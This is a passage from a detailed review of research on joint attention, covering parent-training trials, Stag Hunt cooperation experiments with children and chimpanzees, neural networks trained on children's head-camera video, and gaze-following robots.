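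| Noble and colleagues | 150, aged 2½ to 3 years | Six weeks of interactive reading | Ordinary shared reading | None |
| Burgoyne and colleagues | 372, aged 3 to 4 years | 20 minutes a day, five days a week, for 30 weeks | Storybooks at the end of nursery | Earlier benefits not replicated |

In the first three trials, the training changed how parents behaved, so parents ignoring the advice can't fully explain the weak results for language. McGillion's trial comes closest to showing that following a child's attention speeds up word learning, but the gain appeared only in poorer families and had disappeared by the children's second birthday. The trial also relied on parents' reports of vocabulary, and parents who had practised talking to their infants may have been more likely to notice new words.

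The Uppsala trial ought to be especially informative because its researchers measured the infants' joint attention as well as their language. Its entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, *A roadmap to executive function and language* (2020), lists both among the primary outcomes. The Swedish foundation Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, which helped fund the trial, published a final report, *The Impact of Book-Sharing on Infant Language and Cognitive Development*. It describes a vocabulary benefit at 18 months that depended on how much the parents' support for their children had improved. The report's main results don't include an effect on joint attention, so they don't show whether joint attention contributed to the benefit.

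The researchers were still analysing their data when they wrote that report, and had not yet checked whether the benefit was robust or lasted to 24 months. They had also planned to measure language in three ways and on several occasions, so the problem of multiple tests applies here too. A delayed benefit is plausible, since a ten-month-old needs time to learn words from better conversations, but McGillion's result is a reason to wait for the later measurements.

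None of these four trials isolates joint attention. A parent who practises talking about the infant's focus of attention probably also talks more, and a parent who shares a book introduces new words. To separate these effects, researchers would need to give two groups of parents the same words to use for the same amount of time, and ask only one group to wait until the child was looking.

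## Experiments on shared attention and cooperation in children

Whether shared attention helps partners cooperate is a separate question from whether it helps a child learn words. In a joint task, each partner has to predict what the other will do, and the other's choice depends on the same kind of prediction. Several of the clearest experiments on shared attention and cooperation in young children use a game called the Stag Hunt. AI researchers also train agents on a grid-world version of it.

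Two hunters can each catch a hare alone, or they can catch a stag together. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 5, a hare is worth 1, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing.

| Your choice | Your payoff if your partner hunts the stag | Your payoff if your partner hunts a hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 5 | 0 |
| Hare | 1 | 1 |

If you think your partner will join you with probability p, hunting the stag is worth 5p on average. A hare is worth 1 whatever your partner does, so hunting the stag has the higher average payoff when p is above one fifth. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, you can't gain by betraying a partner who cooperates.

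It is difficult to estimate p, the probability that your partner will join the stag hunt. Suppose you have seen the stag, you think there is a 30% chance that your partner has too, and you think a partner who has seen it will join half the time. Then p is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and taking the hare is the better choice. If you now notice your partner looking at the stag, p rises to 0.5, and hunting the stag becomes the better choice.

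But your partner is making the same calculation about you. If she hasn't noticed that you have seen the stag, she may stick to hares, and once you realise this, p falls again. If you catch each other's eye over the stag, you can each be confident that you have both seen it. Coordinated joint attention should therefore help more than gaze overlap in this game.

### Choosing with and without a look

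*Non-verbal communication enables children's coordination in a "Stag Hunt" game* (Wyman, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2012) tested this with 48 four-year-olds. The child and an adult, each holding a wooden block, sat at the bottom of three sloping tubes. Either player could plug a hole in their own tube and catch a plain sticker. The middle tube carried a nicer sticker and a ball for each of them, but its hole was so large that plugging it took both blocks.

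After training, the child played with a new adult. A barrier hid where she put her block, and the players had to keep quiet because a teddy bear was asleep. When the better prizes appeared, the adult in one condition looked only at the prizes. In the other, she also made eye contact with the child, raised her eyebrows and smiled slightly. In the first round with the better prizes, 19 of 23 children (83%) tried to cooperate after the look, compared with 11 of 23 (48%) without it. Wyman and colleagues used one-tailed tests, but a two-tailed test on the same counts is also significant (p ≈ 0.03).

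The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell why the look worked. It may have established joint attention to the prizes, or the children may have read it as a message such as "let's cooperate". The smile may also just have made a stranger seem friendlier.

Siposova, Tomasello and Carpenter (2018), in *Communicative eye contact signals a commitment to cooperate for young children*, refined this test by having the partner make eye contact in both conditions. Each of 72 five-year-olds played one test round of a similar game with a puppet, and the puppet's operator made the eye contact. A small screen partly blocked the puppet's view of the big prize, so the child couldn't be sure the puppet had seen it. The operator met the child's eyes either with a communicative (ostensive) look, opening her eyes wide and raising her eyebrows, or with a neutral expression. After the communicative look,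 78% of children cooperated, compared with 47% after the neutral one.

That 47% is almost the same as the rate in the earlier experiment when the adult didn't look at the child at all. Eye contact may therefore add little unless the child thinks it is meant as a message. The comparison is loose because the games and ages differed. The neutral look also ended with a glance past the child to one side, which may have made the partner seem distracted. The researchers excluded 44 other children, 13 of them for breaking the rules by telling the partner what they were going to do.

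The second experiment broadly replicates the first with a different game and slightly older children. Tomasello worked on both, so a replication by an independent laboratory would be especially valuable.

### Eye contact as a commitment

If a look can serve as a promise, children should object when their partner breaks it. The puppet in that experiment always went for the small prize, but only one child in each condition protested that it had done wrong. Siposova and colleagues suspected that the children blamed themselves for misreading the look.

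They therefore ran a second experiment with children aged six and seven, and first gave them practice in correcting an adult partner. The child and the adult looked at each other through a tube that showed only the area around the adult's eyes. Each then chose either to jump onto a rug, the "lake", or to sit on a platform, the "beach". Jumping won a big prize only if both did it, while sitting won a small one. The adult always chose the beach.

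The researchers analysed 72 children who had jumped. After a communicative look, 47% protested about a broken commitment, compared with 17% after a neutral look. In both conditions, 75% said they had expected the adult to jump too, so different expectations don't easily explain the difference in protests.

Most of the children who protested complained that the adult hadn't done what she said she would, although she hadn't said anything. During training, she had announced her plan aloud at this point in each round, so the children may have treated the look as a substitute for the words. The protests are good evidence that a look can commit someone when both partners already know what is being decided, but weaker evidence that it can do so without this preparation.

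The look had almost no effect on whether these older children cooperated. The researchers excluded seven children who played alone after a communicative look and eight who did so after a neutral one, so just over 80% cooperated in either case. This time the big prize was more attractive, and both players could see that it was always available. By the calculation above, most children probably already thought p was high enough. A look probably helps most when each partner is unsure what the other has noticed.

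### Children and chimpanzees when the risk goes up

Children also have to coordinate with each other, without an adult to look at them at the right moment. *Coordination strategies of chimpanzees and human children in a Stag Hunt game* (Duguid, Wyman and colleagues, 2014) compared pairs of four-year-olds with pairs of chimpanzees. In the easy version for children, each child was collecting puffed rice from a box when gummy bears appeared at the other end of the room. Both children had to pull ropes to get the sweets, and a child who left the rice couldn't go back to it. Chimpanzees had already played a similar game in an earlier experiment.

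The hard version had better food in the individual boxes. If a hare were worth 3 instead of 1, for example, a hunter would need p above three fifths. The researchers also masked or removed sounds from which players could have learned that the better food had arrived or that their partner had left. In half of the trials, a barrier hid the partners from each other until both had reached the better food.

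| | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees: both partners went for the better food | 91% | 53% |
| Children: both partners went for the better food | 96% | 85% |
| Chimpanzees: either partner communicated before they decided | 0% | 0% |
| Children: either partner communicated before they decided | 4% | 48% |

In the easy version, both species could succeed by having one partner set off and the other follow. In the hard version, the chimpanzees never called or gestured before leaving their food, while the children, whose gummy bears were now inside red balls, began telling each other things like "the balls are there!" Duguid and colleagues conclude that the children kept succeeding because they made sure both partners knew about the better food.

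Talking can't be the whole explanation, though. Even if the children succeeded in every trial in which they talked first, they must also have succeeded in at least 71% of the silent ones to reach 85% overall. That is well above the chimpanzees' 53%, so the children may also have been more willing to take the risk or more confident in their partner. The communication they added was mostly speech. When they could see each other, they also looked at their partner before deciding more often than in the easy version (29% of the time, up from 13%), but the experiment can't show whether looking helped.

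### Feeling closer after watching together

Attending to something together may also make children more willing to interact with the same person afterwards. In *Watching a video together creates social closeness between children and adults* (2020), Wolf and Tomasello had two-and-a-half-year-olds watch a film next to an adult who either watched it too or read a book. The children later approached the adult faster if they had watched together. In *Visually attending to a video together facilitates great ape social closeness* (2019), they had found a similar effect in chimpanzees and bonobos, so the effect doesn't seem to require a uniquely human ability.

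*Human children, but not great apes, become socially closer* (2020) tested whether it matters that both partners know they are watching together. Sixty-four children aged two and a half to three sat behind an adult who was watching the same video. In one condition, she turned and made eye contact as the video started. In the other, she made eye contact only after the video, when the child came back into the room. The children took an average of 16.7 seconds to approach her in the first condition and 33.1 seconds in the second. She looked at the child once in each condition, so the timing of the look must have mattered.

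Nineteen apes took 38.0 seconds after the shared look and 35.0 seconds otherwise. Wolf and Tomasello suggest that only humans become closer by knowing that they are sharing an experience. But the ape result is too imprecise to establish this. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 20 seconds faster after the shared look to about 26 seconds slower, so it includes an effect as large as the children's.

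Approaching an adult who is holding out a toy is also much less demanding than cooperation, because the child has nothing to lose if the adult does something unexpected. The effect on closeness has limits too. In a preregistered study, *Online experience sharing without explicit social interaction does not foster social bonding*, Wolf and Dotson (2025) tested 144 people in the United States over video. Some believed they were watching a clip together with other participants, while the rest watched alone and saw the others looking at their phones. The others were actually recordings, and both groups felt about equally close to them. Wolf and Dotson point out that people can't make real eye contact over video.

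Sharing attention to an object doesn't necessarily make it more appealing. In Wolf's doctoral thesis, *Connecting through Shared Cognition* (2021), children were no more eager to play with a toy after attending to it together with someone, although the pandemic cut data collection short.

### The shared-intentionality thesis and its critics

In *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, Tomasello (2022) uses several of these results to argue that humans differ from other apes mainly in shared intentionality, the ability to coordinate attention and action with others, rather than in being better at reading minds. Other apes follow gaze and know a good deal about what others can see, but according to Tomasello they lack joint attention in the strict sense. Humans may have evolved this ability when they had to find food together or starve.

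Tomasello draws on several kinds of evidence from apes:

- Three chimpanzees raised by humans never held up an object or pointed at one just to share their interest in it, which human infants do from about twelve months.
- When two chimpanzees worked together and one got its reward early, it almost always took the food and left. Children in the same position kept going until their partner had a reward too.
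- Pairs of chimpanzees had to choose the same box out of several. After many trials a pair might settle on one box, but with a new partner they took just as long again. Children got faster with each new partner.

The chimpanzees in the box game had much the same trouble as the agents in the card game described earlier.

Whether apes are ever found to share attention knowingly depends partly on the test. In 1995, Carpenter and Tomasello found that chimpanzees and bonobos raised by humans looked back and forth between an object and a person's face, which researchers commonly counted as joint attention in children. Tomasello now considers this criterion very weak, because an ape or an infant may only be checking that the adult is still there. His objection is reasonable, but it applies equally to the eight-month-olds in the Valencia study. Researchers later developed stricter tests for infants,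 such as whether the infant expects an adult to be surprised by an object the two have already shared. By 2022, nobody had run these tests with apes.

Critics also dispute that only humans make joint commitments. *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes* reports that bonobos and chimpanzees exchanged looks and signals before they began grooming or playing together, and again before they stopped. In a separate experiment, Heesen and colleagues interrupted bonobos and found that they were more likely to return to grooming a partner than to a solitary activity. Tomasello replies that the bonobos may just prefer company, and that a commitment would show in a partner making a sacrifice to keep it or protesting when the other breaks it. This standard is fair, but Tomasello admits that animals without language would have difficulty meeting it. Most of the children's protests in the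 lake and beach game were about what the partner had "said".

In many experiments, chimpanzees have failed to find hidden food when a person pointed to it, and Tomasello takes this as a sign that they don't grasp that the person means to help. The newest challenge to this interpretation comes from Melis, Rossano and colleagues (2026), who suspected in *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged* that the chimpanzees just weren't paying attention. They gave nine chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary a choice of two boxes, one of which held the tools they needed to get some grapes. The chimpanzees chose correctly in 73% of trials when a person called their name, made food grunts and pointed, but in only 53% when the person pointed silently. When the person grunted and looked but didn't point or call their name, they chose correctly in 46% of trials, no better than guessing.

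Melis and colleagues argue that chimpanzees do understand helpful intentions once they are attending. But a chimpanzee that looks up at the sound of its name could also follow the direction of an arm without knowing why the person is pointing. The experiments with shivering faces left the same doubt about infants' gaze following. Still, the earlier failures are now much weaker evidence that chimpanzees can't understand a helpful gesture. The experiments on early rewards and matching boxes don't involve pointing, so this result doesn't weaken that part of Tomasello's case.

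## Neural networks trained on what children see and hear

A child or a chimpanzee who follows a pointing hand may or may not understand why the person is pointing. Simple neural networks avoid this doubt because researchers control their input. Several groups have trained networks on video from cameras that young children wore on their heads. In most cases the networks get only still frames and a transcript of what people were saying at the time, without labels for where anyone was looking or what the speaker meant.

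If such a network learns that "duck" goes with ducks, then the pairing can be learned from words and pictures that occur together. A failure is harder to interpret, because the network may lack a child's eyesight or memory as well as understanding of other people.

The idea being tested is cross-situational learning, a version of the associative account in which the learner tracks which objects tend to be present when people say a word. Critics doubted that this could work in a real home. Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* that earlier models mostly worked from tidy lists of objects people had prepared, which left out the clutter a child has to deal with.

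### How contrastive training works

Most of the newer networks use contrastive training, in which a network learns to match each picture with the words that accompanied it. Suppose a network has only two examples. One shows a toy duck on a rug while someone says "look at the duck", and the other shows a cup on a table while someone says "here's your cup".

1. One part of the network turns each picture into a list of numbers. Another part has a list for every word, and averages these to get one list for each sentence.
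2. The network calculates how similar each picture's list is to each sentence's list. This gives four scores, two for the right pairings and two for the wrong ones.
3. It converts the scores into probabilities that each picture goes with each sentence.
4. It adjusts its numbers slightly to make the right pairings more probable, then starts again.

For the duck picture, let d be its similarity to the duck sentence and c its similarity to the cup sentence. The probability of the right pairing is

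e^(d/τ) / (e^(d/τ) + e^(c/τ)),

where τ is a constant that Vong and Lake (2025) set at 0.07 in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*. If d and c both start at 0.2, the probability is 50%. If training raises d to 0.3, it becomes 81%. The network does the same for the cup picture, and also in the other direction, choosing a picture for each sentence.

With only these two examples, the network could just as well connect "look" with the duck. But people also say "look" about cups and dogs, so over thousands of examples "duck" is the word that goes with ducks most consistently. A weakness of the method is that it treats everything people say as a description of what is in view. If someone says "let's go to the park" in the kitchen, the network will move "park" a little closer to kitchens.

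### From one child to three

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child aged 6 to 25 months. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking hours and contained 37,500 utterances. They then gave the network a word and four frames from the video, one of which showed what the word named. Across 22 categories, it chose the correct frame 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When they shuffled the training data so that utterances no longer matched their frames, accuracy fell to 26.7%, which shows that the network had learned from words and pictures occurring together.

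CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, scored only slightly higher on the same test, at 66.7%. The gap was much wider on photos of 64 kinds of object against a white background, where CLIP scored 99.4% and the child's network 34.7%. The child's network had learned to recognise the things in one child's life much better than other objects of the same kinds.

The network also connected the word "hand" with sand, because the family mostly talked about hands when the child was playing in the sand. A learner with some idea of what the speaker meant would presumably be less likely to make this mistake.

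Vong and Lake repeated the experiment with about 500 hours of video from three children, including the child from the original study. They trained a separate network for each child and tested it on 41 categories, using frames from the same child's video. The best networks scored 51%, 49% and 43%, so the original result wasn't specific to one family. After watching some of the videos, Vong and Lake suspected that the third child's network did worse because the parents often talked to each other about things that weren't in view. Other researchers have since measured how often this happens.

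### How often the words match the view

Referential alignment is the match between what people say and what the child can see at that moment. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, measured it in 325 hours of speech from the families of 19 American children aged 5 to 36 months. They used CLIP to score how well each utterance matched the video frames filmed during it. To check the scores, they asked 80 adults to pick which of four frames went with an utterance, or which of four utterances went with a frame. The adults chose correctly more often when CLIP's score was higher, and about half the time near the cut-off for "highly aligned".

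By this measure, only 12.64% of utterances were highly aligned. The figure was around 16% in some families and closer to 8% in others. Much of the remaining speech was between adults or about things that weren't there, such as the cows a child would see on a trip to Ohio. Alignment was higher for longer utterances and those with more concrete words.

CLIP can score the match between speech and scene too high or too low. It gave a high score to "Should I get you a fork?" in a kitchen with no fork in view, and it missed anything near the edge of the picture. It also didn't count a duck that came into view two seconds after someone said its name. Tan and colleagues left the question of how much of the variation comes from episodes of joint attention to future research.

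### Scaling up to 48 children

Frank and colleagues used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children, which gave them almost 1.7 million pairs of frames and utterances. They also separated learning to see from learning words. The vision networks first learned from images without words, some from about 1.7 billion internet images and others from the children's own video. The researchers then fixed each network's parameters and trained only the connection between its output and the words.

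The test used stock photos of 60 common objects, and the network chose from four each time. With the best internet-trained vision, it was right 81.6% of the time. With vision learned from the children's video, it did far worse, although still better than guessing when it had enough data. Internet-trained vision also did better on a test with frames from the children's cameras, so the stock photos don't explain the gap. The network learned about as well from video of one or a few children as from the same amount of video from many.

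Frank and colleagues conclude that a child could learn concrete nouns from co-occurrence, provided the child can already see well. Where children choose to look may partly explain how they learn to see that well. Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2024), in *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, trained vision networks on head-camera video from 38 toddlers who were also wearing eye trackers. Networks trained on the whole frame recognised the toys 78.4% of the time. Cropping to a small area in the middle of the frame raised this to 83.8%, and centring the crop on the toddler's gaze raised it to 86.3%, so most of the gain came from cropping itself. The networks received no words, and the study didn't examine whether the parent was looking at the same toy.

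### Training on only the useful examples

Frank and colleagues then asked which of their 1.7 million pairs of frames and utterances contributed to learning. They used Google's commercial model Gemini to rate whether each utterance referred to something visible in the frame. Gemini judged that about 10% did, though human ratings of a sample suggest that the true figure is nearer 16%.

A network trained on only the aligned pairs, a tenth of the data, scored 88.8% and made about 40% fewer mistakes than one trained on everything, which scored 81.6%. When the researchers removed the aligned pairs and trained on the rest, accuracy dropped sharply. Removing the same number of unaligned pairs, matched for utterance length and nouns, improved accuracy a little, so the sharp drop wasn't caused by losing too much data or too many examples of the test words.

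In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) directly varied the alignment between images and text by giving a growing share of captioned photos the wrong captions. They trained a contrastive network and a generative one, which learns to write captions, and tested both on words and grammar, where guessing would score 50%.

| Share of captions shuffled | Contrastive network | Generative network |
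|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 61.9% |
| 25% | 65.9% | 57.7% |
| 50% | 64.6% | 55.3% |
| 75% | 61.2% | 50.9% |
| All | 48.8% | 49.4% |

The networks become less accurate as alignment falls, but the contrastive network lost surprisingly little accuracy, only about five points, when three quarters of its captions were wrong. The wrong captions vary at random, so their effects largely cancel out, while the correct ones consistently refer to the same object.

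Lin and colleagues trained the same two kinds of network on 863 hours of children's video, and the networks scored only 53.6% and 50.5%. Poor alignment is probably part of the reason, but the table suggests it may not be the whole reason, at least for the contrastive network. Another reason could be that these networks had to learn to see from the children's video alone. The test also included rarer words, adjectives and grammar, which made it harder in some ways than Frank and colleagues' test of common nouns. These differences make the two results easier to reconcile.

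### A visible object is not a shared one

Alignment requires only that the named object is visible, so the filtering experiment is not by itself evidence for joint attention. If a mother with her back turned says "I must wash that duck" while the child plays with a ball next to it, her words are aligned with what the child sees, although neither of them is looking at the duck. Joint attention can also occur without alignment, as when they both peer into an empty bath and she asks where the duck has gone.

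The hidden-toy experiments described earlier are an even clearer case, because toddlers connected a word with a toy they couldn't see. A contrastive network given the same scene would have connected the word with the bucket that hid the toy.

The filter also depended on a model that already knew what the words meant, whereas a child who doesn't yet know "duck" can't discard the occasions when no duck is in view. The experiment therefore shows how valuable a good filter would be, but not how a child might get one. Gemini was also instructed to give the highest ratings to prominent, central objects, so the aligned pairs were probably easier to learn from in other ways.

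Joint attention could be such a filter. A child who checks what the speaker is attending to has some idea which words refer to something nearby. Caregivers could also do the filtering by naming what the child is already looking at. The recordings would then already pair those names with what the child sees, and a network without any social abilities would benefit from this. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that the child's actions, attention and social engagement implicitly support their model.

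None of these experiments compares aligned pairs in which the child and caregiver were both attending to the named object with aligned pairs in which they weren't. That comparison would show whether shared focus makes an example more useful than visibility alone. It wouldn't test whether being aware of shared attention matters, because the network has no such awareness in either case.

### Adding gaze and other social cues

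Tsutsui, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) came closest to a test of gaze in *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning*. They trained a network on 1,459 moments when parents named a toy during play with 34 children aged 15 to 24 months. Eye trackers recorded where each child was looking, and the researchers blurred the rest of the picture to imitate human sight. The network had to choose among 24 names, so guessing would be right about 4% of the time.

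| Naming events used for training | Number of events | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Child's attention spread over several things | 709 | 23.3% |
| Child's attention mostly on one toy | 750 | 30.5% |
| Attention mostly on the named toy | 298 | 39.3% |
| Attention mostly on a different toy | 298 | 8.4% |

The network learned somewhat better when the child concentrated on one toy, whichever toy it was. It learned much better when that was the toy the parent meant, even with fewer than half as many examples. A child can tell when they are concentrating, but needs some clue to what the parent is talking about to know whether they have the right toy. The child could get that clue by following the parent's gaze or hands. In this experiment, though, human coders identified the toy the parent meant, and the comparison didn't take into account whether the parent was looking at it.

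Some researchers have built such clues into the learner. *Pragmatically Framed Cross-Situational Noun Learning Using Computational Reinforcement Models* (Najnin and Banerjee, 2018) describes a 2007 model by Yu and Ballard that learned either from co-occurrence alone or with the addition of the speaker's visual attention, the stress and melody of the speaker's voice, or both. It did best with both. Najnin and Banerjee's own models also did better with voice cues, but all of them received the object of joint attention, so the comparison can't show how much joint attention helped.

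Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum's 2009 model treats the speaker's intention as a hidden choice of which visible objects to talk about, and infers the intentions and the word meanings together. This brings it closer to the social-pragmatic account, but it assumes that every choice is equally likely, so it includes very little information about how people behave. Like Yu and Ballard's model, it used lists of objects that people had compiled by hand.

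A newer model, described in *From joint attention to shared symbols* (Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa, 2026), shows how two learners could arrive at the same words through joint attention. Two simulated agents get different noisy views of the same object. One proposes a word for it, and the other is more likely to accept the word if it fits its own view. By taking turns, the agents learned to group 256 objects into the right four categories better than agents in the comparison conditions. Because both always observe the same object, a word that one finds useful tends to suit the other too. The model takes the shared object as given, and Taniguchi and colleagues say it doesn't explain how partners become aware of sharing attention or form communicative intentions.

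The models with social cues are mostly small or simplified, and the large models trained on home video have none. Lin and colleagues list gaze, pointing and joint attention among the things that might help a network learn from such video, but they haven't tested this.

### Why children speed up

The networks also learn at a different pace from children. Frank and colleagues estimated that their full training dataset amounts to about seven months of a child's life, assuming 4,000 waking hours a year and 697 utterances an hour. One-year-olds have had more experience than that and recognise few of the test words, but in their second year they improve much faster than the networks do with extra data.

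This comparison is rough because the children's scores are estimates from parent checklists and the networks went through the same pairs 20 times in random order. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) presents a method for learning from the recordings as a continuous stream, which is more like a child's situation.

Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, found the same difference using checklists for 1,841 children and language models that learn from text alone. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

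(age)^κ.

A κ of 1 means that every hour of experience counts equally, and a higher κ means that later hours count for more. In the five groups of children studied, the average κ was between 10.6 and 13.3. If 9% of children say a word at 18 months, about 12% would say it at two years with a κ of 1, compared with about 68% with a κ of 10.6. For language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, κ was close to 1.

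The checklists count words that children say, so some of the acceleration may come from children getting better at speaking. Frank also suggests that older children remember more, process speech faster and use the words they know to work out new ones. They also get better at inferring what people mean, and joint attention might contribute to this. Joint attention improves quickly over the same period, but so do the other abilities. The networks undergo none of these changes, so their slower progress can't show which of the changes explains the difference.

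## Robots and vision models that follow a person's gaze

The large networks trained on children's video get no direct information about what a caregiver is attending to. A machine that could follow a person's gaze would get some, and roboticists have worked on such machines since the late 1990s. Designers first built the whole skill into the robot. In *How does an infant acquire the ability of joint attention?* (2003), Nagai, Hosoda and Asada instead wanted a robot to learn it from experience, as an infant does.

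Their robot had two cameras that could turn and tilt. A person playing the caregiver sat opposite and looked at one of several objects. Each trial had the same steps:

1. The robot points its cameras at the caregiver and takes an image of the face.
2. It turns to an object. At first, it nearly always picks the one with the largest patch of bright colour, wherever the caregiver is looking.
3. Once an object is near the centre of its view, it trains a small neural network to link the image of the face with the movement it has just made.
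4. As training goes on, the network increasingly chooses the movement instead of the colour detector.

The robot gets no feedback on whether it has found the object the caregiver is looking at. It trains on every object it centres in its view, so with ten objects, about nine in ten of its early training examples are wrong.

The robot can still learn to follow gaze because its wrong looks are spread over many spots. Suppose there are ten objects and 50 spots where they could be, and the caregiver looks towards the same spot on 1,000 trials. The objects are rearranged every time, with one always in that spot, and the robot looks at one at random. It looks at the caregiver's object about 100 times. The other 900 looks are spread over 49 spots, or about 18 each. The right spot comes up about five times as often as any other, even though 90% of the looks are wrong.

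The robot's network can learn the same regularity without keeping such a tally. The share of correct lessons also rises as the network makes more of the choices. If it makes half of them and gets 80% right, while bright colours guide the other half and 10% of those are right, the share of correct lessons is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%.

This only works if the distractions move around. A red lamp that always stood in the same place could draw 300 of the 1,000 looks, far more than the right spot would. Nagai and colleagues recorded 125 examples of a person looking at an object, then ran the training in simulation with the other objects placed at random, so they didn't test a fixed distraction. Under these conditions, the robot's success rate rose from chance to a high level, even with ten objects.

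With five objects, the robot first learned to find the object the caregiver was looking at when it was already in view, and later to turn to objects outside its view. Infants seem to go through similar stages between 6 and 18 months, and Nagai and colleagues suggest that their model could explain why. But psychologists had already described those stages in 1991, so the robot matched a known pattern. The researchers had also fixed in advance how quickly the network would take over from the colour detector.

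### Following gaze because it pays

Nagai's robot gets no reward for finding the caregiver's object, but Triesch, Teuscher and colleagues (2006), in *Gaze following*, propose that infants do, because caregivers tend to look at things that infants find interesting. An infant will see more interesting things when it happens to look the same way as the caregiver, and will gradually learn to follow the caregiver's gaze on purpose. The infant doesn't need to understand that the caregiver is seeing anything.

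They tested this with a simulated infant that learns by reinforcement. It receives a reward of 1 for looking at the caregiver's face or at a toy, and nothing for looking at an empty place. The reward fades as the infant keeps looking:

reward = R × e^(−βt),

where R is the starting reward, t is the time spent looking and β is how quickly the infant gets bored. Without boredom, the best policy would be to stare at the caregiver forever.

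The toy sits in one of ten places and moves occasionally. When it moves, the caregiver looks at its new place 75% of the time. An infant that looks away from the caregiver at random has a 10% chance of finding the toy, while one that follows the caregiver's gaze has a 75% chance, provided the toy hasn't moved again.

The simulated infant first learned to keep looking back at the caregiver's face and then to follow the caregiver's gaze. When the caregiver looked at the toy only 25% of the time, following gaze would still have been better than guessing, but it was too unreliable for the infant to learn quickly. The infant remained very poor at it throughout 100,000 steps, or about seven hours of simulated play.

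Some evidence from real infants fits this account. Corkum and Moore trained eight-month-olds to follow an adult's gaze by showing them something interesting when they did. Ishikawa and colleagues found that a woman's track record also affected whether infants followed her gaze. But eye contact led infants to follow her gaze whatever her record, which fits better with natural pedagogy.

Corkum and Moore also found it harder to train infants to look in the opposite direction to the adult than in the same direction. If infants were only learning what predicts a reward, both rules should be about equally easy to learn. Triesch and colleagues reply that a turning head draws an infant's eyes along with it, and that some of the infants may already have been able to follow gaze. Both explanations are plausible, but the first means that infants start with a useful bias and don't learn the skill entirely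 from rewards.

The model may also explain why some autistic children rarely follow gaze. When Triesch and colleagues made the caregiver's face unpleasant to look at, the simulated infant looked at the caregiver 1% of the time, compared with 49% in the normal version. It still learned, though slowly, which way to look when it did see the caregiver's face. This could explain a finding that autistic children can follow gaze when asked, though they may rarely do it unprompted. The explanation fits less well with the Uppsala finding that infants later diagnosed with autism do follow gaze.

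Another prediction is that infants with less face-to-face contact will learn more slowly. Gredebäck and colleagues' study of four countries found no significant differences at nine months, despite very different living conditions. Perhaps nearly all infants get enough practice by then, but a theory that relies on experience would be easier to believe if differences in experience led to some measurable difference in learning.

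*Learning to share* (Deák, Triesch and colleagues, 2013) gives preliminary results on when infants start to follow gaze. The researchers tested 32 infants every month from 4 to 12 months of age. Screens around the room played videos, which infants saw sooner if they followed an adult's gaze or pointing. Six-month-olds didn't follow gaze even to screens in front of them. Some infants reliably followed it to screens at the side from nine or ten months, and few followed it to screens behind them even at twelve months. This is later than in the experiments with shivering faces, where six-month-olds followed gaze to one of two toys on a screen. A learning theory predicts a gradual start, but infants' eyesight and control of attention also mature during these months.

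### A robot's prediction tested on infants

A model is more convincing if it predicts something nobody has yet looked for. Silverstein, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages*, found such a prediction in a different robot, which Nagai, Asada and Hosoda described in 2006. That robot learned to follow gaze left and right before up and down, because the images of the person's face varied more from side to side. It received feedback on its errors, whereas the robot above learned by itself. Nagai (2005), in *Cognitive Developmental Modeling of Joint Attention*, makes a similar distinction between robots that learn by themselves and robots whose performance a caregiver evaluates.

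Silverstein and colleagues showed infants a photograph of a face with four copies of the same object around it, one on each side, one above and one below. The face looked straight ahead for a second, then its eyes shifted to one of the objects. The table shows the time infants spent looking at that object as a percentage of the time they spent looking at all four. Infants who ignored the eyes and had no favourite position would score 25%.

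| Age | Infants | Eyes looked left or right | Eyes looked up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 20 | 33% | 34% |
| 12 months | 40 | 34% | 18% |
| 18 months | 20 | 34% | 17% |

Silverstein and colleagues conclude that six-month-olds can't follow gaze either sideways or up and down, and that older infants can follow it only sideways. They say this confirms the main prediction drawn from the robot. They didn't find the last stage, in which infants also follow gaze up and down, even at 18 months. They also point out that the theory of natural pedagogy predicts gaze following at six months in this experiment, because the face made eye contact first.

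The evidence is weaker than this suggests. The six-month-olds' averages are about as high as the older infants' sideways scores, and the younger group's test statistics don't match its averages. The standard test for a difference in the pattern between 6 and 12 months wasn't significant (p = 0.10), although a Bayesian analysis favoured a difference.

The older infants' scores could also be explained more simply if the infants ignored the eyes and just preferred the objects at the sides. If they gave each of those about 33% of their time and each of the others about 17%, they would score 33% when the eyes looked sideways and 17% when the eyes looked up or down, which is almost exactly what happened. The control trials don't rule this out, because they showed only one object at a time. A better check would be whether infants look at the left-hand object more when the eyes turn left than when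 they turn elsewhere.

Even so, this is a rare case where research on a robot has led to a new question for psychologists to test on children. The model also predicts that the adult gaze that infants see at home varies more from side to side than up and down, which researchers could check without testing infants' gaze following.

### What gaze following leaves out

Kaplan and Hafner (2006) argue in *The challenges of joint attention* that even a robot that followed gaze perfectly would not be capable of joint attention. They describe several situations in which two robots look at the same thing without sharing attention. Both may turn towards a toy that squeaks, or happen to notice the same ball. One may follow the other's gaze because this has led to interesting sights before, while the other pays no attention to the robot following it. All of these could count as gaze overlap.

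Kaplan and Hafner list four skills that joint attention requires:

- **Attention detection** is working out what a partner is attending to, for example by following their gaze.
- **Attention manipulation** is directing a partner's attention, for example by pointing or speaking.
- **Social coordination** includes taking turns and swapping roles in a game.
- **Intentional understanding** is treating oneself and others as having goals, and recognising that other people's may be different.

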